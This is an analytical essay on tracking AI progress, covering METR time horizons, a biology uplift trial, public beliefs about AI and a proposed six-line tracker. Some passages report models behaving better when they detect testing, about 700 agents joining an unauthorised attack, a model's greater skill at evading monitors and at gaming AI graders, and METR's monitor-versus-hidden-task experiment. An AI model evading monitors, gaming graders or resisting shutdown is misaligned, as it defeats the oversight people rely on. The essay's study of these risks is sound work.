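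By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was solving almost all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games with the help of memory features. Readers who had learned from the supplement that AI was bad at games, but not that this weakness might be temporary, would have been out of date and unprepared for the change.

Keeping the argument separate from the evidence makes the argument harder to test, though. When AI fails at a game, the supplement treats the failure as temporary, and when AI succeeds, the success looks like confirmation, so neither result tests the argument much. A better test would be a long period in which money and researchers kept entering the field but AI stopped overcoming obstacles. The supplement could specify in advance how long that period would have to be to count against the argument.

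A date also helps only readers who notice it. Someone who skims the page in November 2026 may still conclude that AI can't play Pokémon. If time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would have grown about twentyfold by then from their July 2025 level.

### A trial of last year's models

Experiments with people go out of date differently, because each one takes months and researchers can't quickly repeat it for each new model. Between June and August 2025, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps beginners do practical biology. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into a group that could use AI models and a group that had only the internet. The participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code, and the researchers judging the results didn't know who had used AI.

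Only 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of the group without it (about five) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but differences of that size could be due to chance. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.6 (a large benefit).

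*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong and colleagues, appeared in February 2026, when the models it tested were already more than half a year old. The title includes the date of the models. When people shorten the finding to "AI doesn't help amateurs in the lab", they leave out the date, and the claim seems to cover every later model.

We can't use the factors in the table to correct the trial's result, because time horizons measure software work. A model might become ten times better at software work and only slightly better at helping a beginner who has contaminated a dish of cells. The trial's age makes us less sure how much newer models would help, but it doesn't show that they would help more. A firm answer about the models of November 2026 would require another trial.

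The trial is still better evidence on this question than a newer score on a written biology test, because it measured whether models help with laboratory work. The models of mid-2025 already did well on such tests, yet their help made little measurable difference in the laboratory.

### Why readers are further behind than the evidence

Even someone who reads only this month's articles has an outdated view of AI, partly because people judge it by the systems they have tried. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 American adults in February and March 2025, 34% said they had ever used ChatGPT. That share has probably risen, but many people who tried a chatbot once have not tried one again. Mollick thinks most people who remember the early years of AI remember GPT-4, the best model from early 2023 to early 2024. By his count, 180 models are now better than GPT-4 was at its release, and 19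 of them can run on a phone.

People who do go back may use a free version, which is often a weaker model or a strong one limited to brief reasoning. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Intelligence Index only at its most expensive setting, so hardly any casual users saw the performance reported in the headlines.

The public may not have access to the strongest models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the three unreleased models in METR's study of Anthropic as better than any the public had seen. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the acceleration shows up only when these models are counted. Outsiders who relied on released models could therefore have missed it even if they analysed the data correctly. They also can't check much of what METR saw, because of Anthropic's redactions.

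These delays add up, and each one multiplies the error. Suppose a company keeps a model internal for three and a half months, testing takes another two weeks, and a book about the model appears six months after that. The book's first readers will be ten months behind the frontier. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the time horizon given in the book will be too low by a factor of about seven.

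Corrections add a further delay because people go on repeating the original figure. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart with a horizon of more than 14 hours. On 3 March it fixed the mistake in its curve-fitting, which cut the figure to about 12 hours. Two weeks later, in an article on how people misunderstand the chart, Thompson wrote that METR had announced more than 14 hours. That was true, but a reader would have taken it as the current estimate. METR's own questions and answers beside the chart still give GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, although METR raised its estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

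### What the public believes

Pollsters more often ask whether people like or fear AI than what they think it can do. But in August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, polled about 2,300 American adults and asked what ChatGPT is doing when it answers a question.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up an exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Predicting which words come next from patterns it has learned | 28% |
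| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background is writing the answer | 6% |

The second answer correctly describes how a language model produces text, although ChatGPT can also search the web. Two thirds of respondents chose a database or a script. Someone who pictures AI that way has no reason to expect it to prove a new theorem, or to break into a company's computers by a route nobody has written down. News of either would sound to them like hype or a different technology.

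Other people credit AI with more than the evidence supports. The AIMS survey collected 3,500 responses from American adults in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, one in five believed that some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have experiences. The median guess was that sentient AI would arrive in five years.

Neither survey directly measures what people think AI can do, and both are now old. A person can misunderstand how a chatbot works and still judge its usefulness well from experience. Still, the surveys suggest that it is too simple to say the public is behind. Some people think AI looks up stored answers and others think of it as a mind, and a new time horizon wouldn't correct either belief.

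### Updating too often

Constantly updating an explanation won't necessarily make it more accurate, because each new estimate contains error as well as information. At a doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 21% a month, or 4.5% a week, while METR's margin of error is a factor of two in each direction even in good conditions. If two models are equally capable and METR measures each with an independent error of that size, the newer one will appear at least 50% better about one time in five, which could be misreported as an acceleration in progress.

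In practice this happens less often, because METR tests the models on the same tasks, so some of the errors cancel out. Even so, METR wrote in a January note that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A 20% gain is less than a month of progress at the latest rate.

METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that of a model released two months earlier, and Lee thought it had done a lot to create the impression of acceleration. METR's own staff urged people on Twitter not to treat the figure as exact. Later results suggest that growth had become faster, as some people announced in February, but that one estimate was too uncertain to give them good grounds for saying so.

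Readers can also lose trust when estimates reverse. A week after METR's January note, the new set of tasks raised Opus 4.5's estimated time horizon by 11%, to 5 hours 20 minutes. Five weeks later, the curve-fitting correction cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A full 20% cut would have put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 16 minutes, below its original estimate, although the model hadn't changed. The new tasks had also lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 (METR, 2026). Each revision improved the measurement, but someone who saw only the headlines could conclude that the experts kept changing their minds.

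The AI Futures Project had the same problem when it moved its forecasts to later dates in 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026. The first shift came mostly from a change in the group's model, though some critics treated it as an admission of failure.

METR's revisions barely changed the long-run rate, which was the same with the old tasks as with the new ones. A reader who checked the chart's slope twice a year would have missed most of the corrections but little that mattered. The exception was that the slope since 2024 was steeper, though nobody could be confident of that from a single new point.

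## A tracker of AI progress for general readers, worked through

A general reader can follow the parts of AI progress that matter for superintelligence and loss of control by checking about six measures every four months or so. Choosing them is the hard part, because companies and researchers publish hundreds of scores, and most have little bearing on either.

### What belongs in a tracker

A measure is worth following if it passes five tests.

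1. It bears on a particular step between today's systems and superintelligence or loss of control. The share of AI research that AI can do without help passes this test. A model's place in a league table fails it, because no step depends on who is first.
2. Someone publishes it regularly. A single result can't show a trend.
3. Its method is public, so outsiders can look for mistakes.
4. It has room left to rise. FrontierMath Tier 4, now saturated, fails this test.
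5. Readers know what the publisher stands to gain. A company that sells AI agents can publish honest figures about how well they work, but people should know that it sells them.

Few measures pass all five. The most relevant evidence often comes from inside AI companies, which have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret.

### Four public trackers

METR has no fixed schedule for its time-horizon page and updates it when it has a result. The log lists 17 entries from March 2025 to May 2026, slightly more than one a month, but some months, such as October 2025 and January 2026, have none. METR handles revisions fairly openly. It keeps the results from its original tasks online beside those from version 1.1, and it publishes the raw data and its analysis code. When it changed the tasks in January 2026, it remeasured only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some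 needed extensive changes to the software that runs them, and some had never been close to the frontier. The log entries are terse. In the one for 3 March, METR says it corrected a mistake but not how much the figures changed.

Readers can have some confidence in the rate of growth on this page, but not in the exact horizon of any model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested what happens if METR's human completion times are wrong. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting the people who failed at a task raised them by 28% to 47%. Nobody has reviewed this analysis, and AI wrote nearly all of its code. It also didn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

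METR (2026) had found a possible error in the opposite direction, estimating in March that allowing for noise in the human times might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%. If both corrections are right, they roughly cancel out. METR also found that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% when it left out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. This shows how much one figure can depend on a few tasks. It isn't evidence of cheating, because the model's high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate.

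Equal multiples on the chart aren't equally hard steps either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed 30 minutes by the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o1 reached 40 minutes by Lee's account, so the similar difficulty of shorter tasks can't explain why growth has been faster since then.

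Private philanthropies provide most of METR's funding, according to The Indian Express. AI companies give it computing credits, but no cash, in exchange for help with testing. It shares a building in Berkeley with several AI safety groups, including the AI Futures Project. These ties don't make its measurements wrong, but many of the people closest to METR already think AI is dangerous.

Epoch AI's benchmark hub collects results from many tests and adds more as new models come out. Scores on its main index can change for old models as well as new ones, because Epoch calculates them all together. Epoch also rewrites or downgrades faulty benchmarks, as it did with FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified in 2026. Readers can use the hub to see whether the best models are improving faster than before, but not to learn what a model with a score of 167 can do. Epoch is a research organisation, but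 OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath.

The UK's AI Security Institute published the first edition of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. It covers safeguards and self-replication, which the other three trackers mostly leave out. The report describes trends across models, so it isn't very useful for looking up a particular one. Outsiders also can't repeat the institute's most sensitive tests. The institute is part of the government, so it has no product to sell, but it relies on companies' cooperation to test models before release.

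Stanford University's AI Index comes out every spring. It is the broadest of the four, covering investment, law and public opinion as well as test results, and it is a good source for changes over several years but a bad one for what AI can do now. A December figure published in April is about 15 months old when the next edition comes out the following spring. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow about 18-fold in that time. Mistakes may also stay in circulation until the next edition.

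Readers who want to track the speed of progress need METR's page and Epoch's hub, and can use the yearly report for background. None of the four sources regularly reports how often AI agents do things that nobody authorised.

### Six lines to follow

The tracker below uses the latest figures available at the end of November 2026.

| What to follow | Latest dated value | Publisher | What a rise would mean | What it would not mean |
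|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks (50% time horizon) | About 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra (published November 2026) | METR, through press reports | AI can attempt larger pieces of checkable work | AI can work alone for that long, or do such tasks reliably |
| Work needing judgment | Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests (November 2026) | METR, as reported by Newsroom America | AI may soon help to choose research as well as carry it out | AI can direct a research programme |
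| Success on real work | 46% of 2-to-4-hour tasks and 35% of 4-to-8-hour tasks, without help (October 2026) | OpenAI | Researchers can hand over more of their work | The models alone caused the rise, since researchers choose what to delegate |
| AI's contribution to AI research | Progress 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with about 80% of the increase due to AI (October 2026) | METR, on Anthropic | Later models will arrive sooner | Research runs itself, or other companies have sped up as much |
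| Unauthorised actions | About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face (July 2026) | METR and Redwood Research | Agents break rules more often or in larger groups | The agents want power, or people can't stop them |
| Safeguards (time from first alert to containment) | 23 days (June and July 2026) | OpenAI | People are slower to act on warnings | Safeguards are worse, since an earlier alert also lengthens the gap |

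Only the first line passes all five tests. METR has just begun to publish results on judgment. OpenAI has published only two reports on real work and changed its method between them. The figure for AI research comes from one heavily redacted study of one company, and the last two lines come from a single incident.

It is better to keep the weak lines and label them as weak than to drop everything except the first line. With only that line, the tracker would record only how capable AI is becoming, and readers might mistake a lack of news about control for good news.

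Some of the gaps could close soon. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies track and disclose signs of recursive self-improvement, according to the iXBT article about OpenAI's November report. Naam wants a "race to the top" in which companies compete to publish such data. He criticises Anthropic for not releasing figures as detailed as OpenAI's, even though the company says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

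Unauthorised actions are harder to measure in a test. According to METR's progress report from early 2026, AI systems can usually detect when they are being tested and can behave better in response, so a low rate of bad behaviour in a test may not hold outside it. METR was considering highly realistic simulations, probes of a model's internal activity that might reveal when it is treating a situation as a test, and ways for companies to record real incidents. A count of real incidents would not be distorted by models behaving better in tests, but it would also rise if companies became better at noticing incidents or more willing to admit them.

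METR has run an experiment that could become a regular measure of safeguards. It gave agents a second task alongside their assigned one and asked another model to spot which agents were doing it. Success depended on how capable the monitor was relative to the agent. The share of hidden tasks that the best monitor catches when the best agent tries to hide them would be more informative than the length of one company's delay. OpenAI does publish one safety figure that looks like a regular measure. TechRadar reports that staff contributions to safety and alignment work rose 77% between January and September, though more work on safety doesn't show that the safeguards hold.

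METR (2025) announced a plan to publish regular assessments of whether the AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of loss of control. METR would assess each company separately and combine the results. If the assessments appear on schedule, they could replace the tracker's last two lines.

### Writing an entry that lasts

Suppose a newsletter had printed this in May 2026:

> AI can now work by itself for 16 hours, and its abilities double every few months. It will soon be able to do anything we can.

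Readers can't tell which AI this is about, how often it succeeds or what it was doing. "Now" will be wrong by autumn. The first claim is also false, because the 16 hours are how long the tasks take a person. A better entry would be:

> Much of AI research is programming, so AI that can complete longer programming tasks could speed up the development of better AI, though it would still need good judgment about what to study. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, and an 80% chance of completing tasks that take about 3 hours. We last checked this on 31 May 2026 and will check again by 30 September. We will expect slower progress if the next two models to set a METR record can both only handle tasks less than half as long as the trend predicts.

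The new version is about four times as long, but its author can maintain it. The first paragraph contains an argument that may last for years. The second contains evidence that will go out of date within months, but because it gives the model, date and success rate, it will still be true of May 2026. At each check, the author replaces only the second paragraph, unless something has happened that affects the argument.

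The date of the next check should depend on how quickly the figure grows and how uncertain it is. Checking is worthwhile once the expected growth is as large as the likely error. If a figure doubles every *d* months and could be wrong by a factor of *e*, that takes

*d* × log₂(*e*) months.

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error factor of 2 gives 3.6 months between checks, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 gives 4.3 months. Checking every four months is a reasonable compromise. Figures published less often, such as OpenAI's success rates, need checking only when a new report comes out.

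Corrections should stay visible in the log. A useful entry gives the old value, the new one and the reason: "3 March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 lowered from more than 14 hours to about 12, because METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting." Readers who remember the old number can then see that the model didn't get worse.

The last rule is to write down in advance what would change the conclusion. After a surprising result, it is easy to find reasons why it doesn't count. For the six-line tracker, an author might commit to the following:

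- Two record models in a row with horizons more than double what the trend predicts would mean that progress on long tasks has sped up. Two below half would mean that it has slowed down.
- If OpenAI's agents passed 80% on four-to-eight-hour tasks without a change in method or in the mix of tasks, poor performance on real work would no longer be a good reason to expect a long delay.
- If a study at a second company found that AI alone had doubled the pace of research, the acceleration would no longer look like something peculiar to Anthropic.
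- If agents kept running after their developer had tried to shut them down, the author would have to reconsider whether people could still correct such systems.

Other authors could reasonably choose different thresholds, as long as they publish them before the results arrive and say what they will do if a result crosses one. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for its own research follows this rule because, as Rodriguez describes, the company also said in advance which security measures it wanted in place before reaching the threshold.

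### When a new model sets a record

Now suppose a company releases a model in mid-January 2027 and announces record scores on a dozen benchmarks. The tracker does not change on launch day, because the scores come from the developer and none of the six lines uses them. The author might add a note that a new model is out and METR has not measured it yet.

In February, METR publishes a 50% horizon of 130 hours. The previous record was about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra, which came out four and a half months before the new model. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the trend predicted

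40 × 2^(4.5/3.6) ≈ 95 hours.

The result is 37% above the trend. With METR's usual margin of error, the true figure could be from 65 to 260 hours, and the trend value of 95 hours is well within that range.

The author should change the horizon on the first line but leave the doubling time alone until METR fits the whole trend again, because a doubling time calculated from the two records is too uncertain. Growth from 40 hours to 130 in four and a half months is one doubling every 2.6 months. But if we use the ends of the range instead of 130, we get anything from 1.7 to 6.4 months, even if the figure for Astra is exactly right.

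The new model doesn't meet the condition for announcing an acceleration either, since it would have needed a horizon above 190 hours, followed by a second model just as far ahead. Requiring two models protects against luck. If METR's estimates for Astra and the new models all have independent errors of the usual size, a model that is exactly on trend will appear to be at more than double the trend about one time in twelve. Two models in a row will do so about one time in forty. (The chance doesn't fall further because an estimate for Astra that was too low would make both of its successors look good.)

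The other five lines stay as they were. A longer horizon gives some reason to expect higher success on real work, but that line records what OpenAI measured, and the author shouldn't fill it in by guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows how much test results and success on real work can differ. At their best settings, OpenAI's new models roughly matched Anthropic's on most of OpenAI's launch charts, at a much lower price. Yet thezvi reports that most user feedback was negative, because Astra often misjudged what users wanted. It also seemed very good at producing whatever an AI grader would reward, which is a reason to be careful with any record on a test scored by AI.

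The lines on unauthorised actions and safeguards might need a note even if their values don't change. An author who looked only for new records would have missed GPT-6.2 Astra's greater skill at evading monitors, which OpenAI reported in its safety document. That arguably mattered more for the loss-of-control scenario than any of the model's scores. For the imaginary model of January 2027, the author should therefore read the developer's safety document as well as METR's page.

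Assuming the document contains nothing alarming, three sentences are enough to tell readers about the update:

> METR estimates that the new model, released in January 2027, has a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about 130 hours, though the true figure could be half or twice that. This is a record but close to the 2026 trend, so we have not changed our view of how fast AI is improving. The test doesn't show how well the model does work that needs judgment or whether it follows instructions. We will check again by the end of June.
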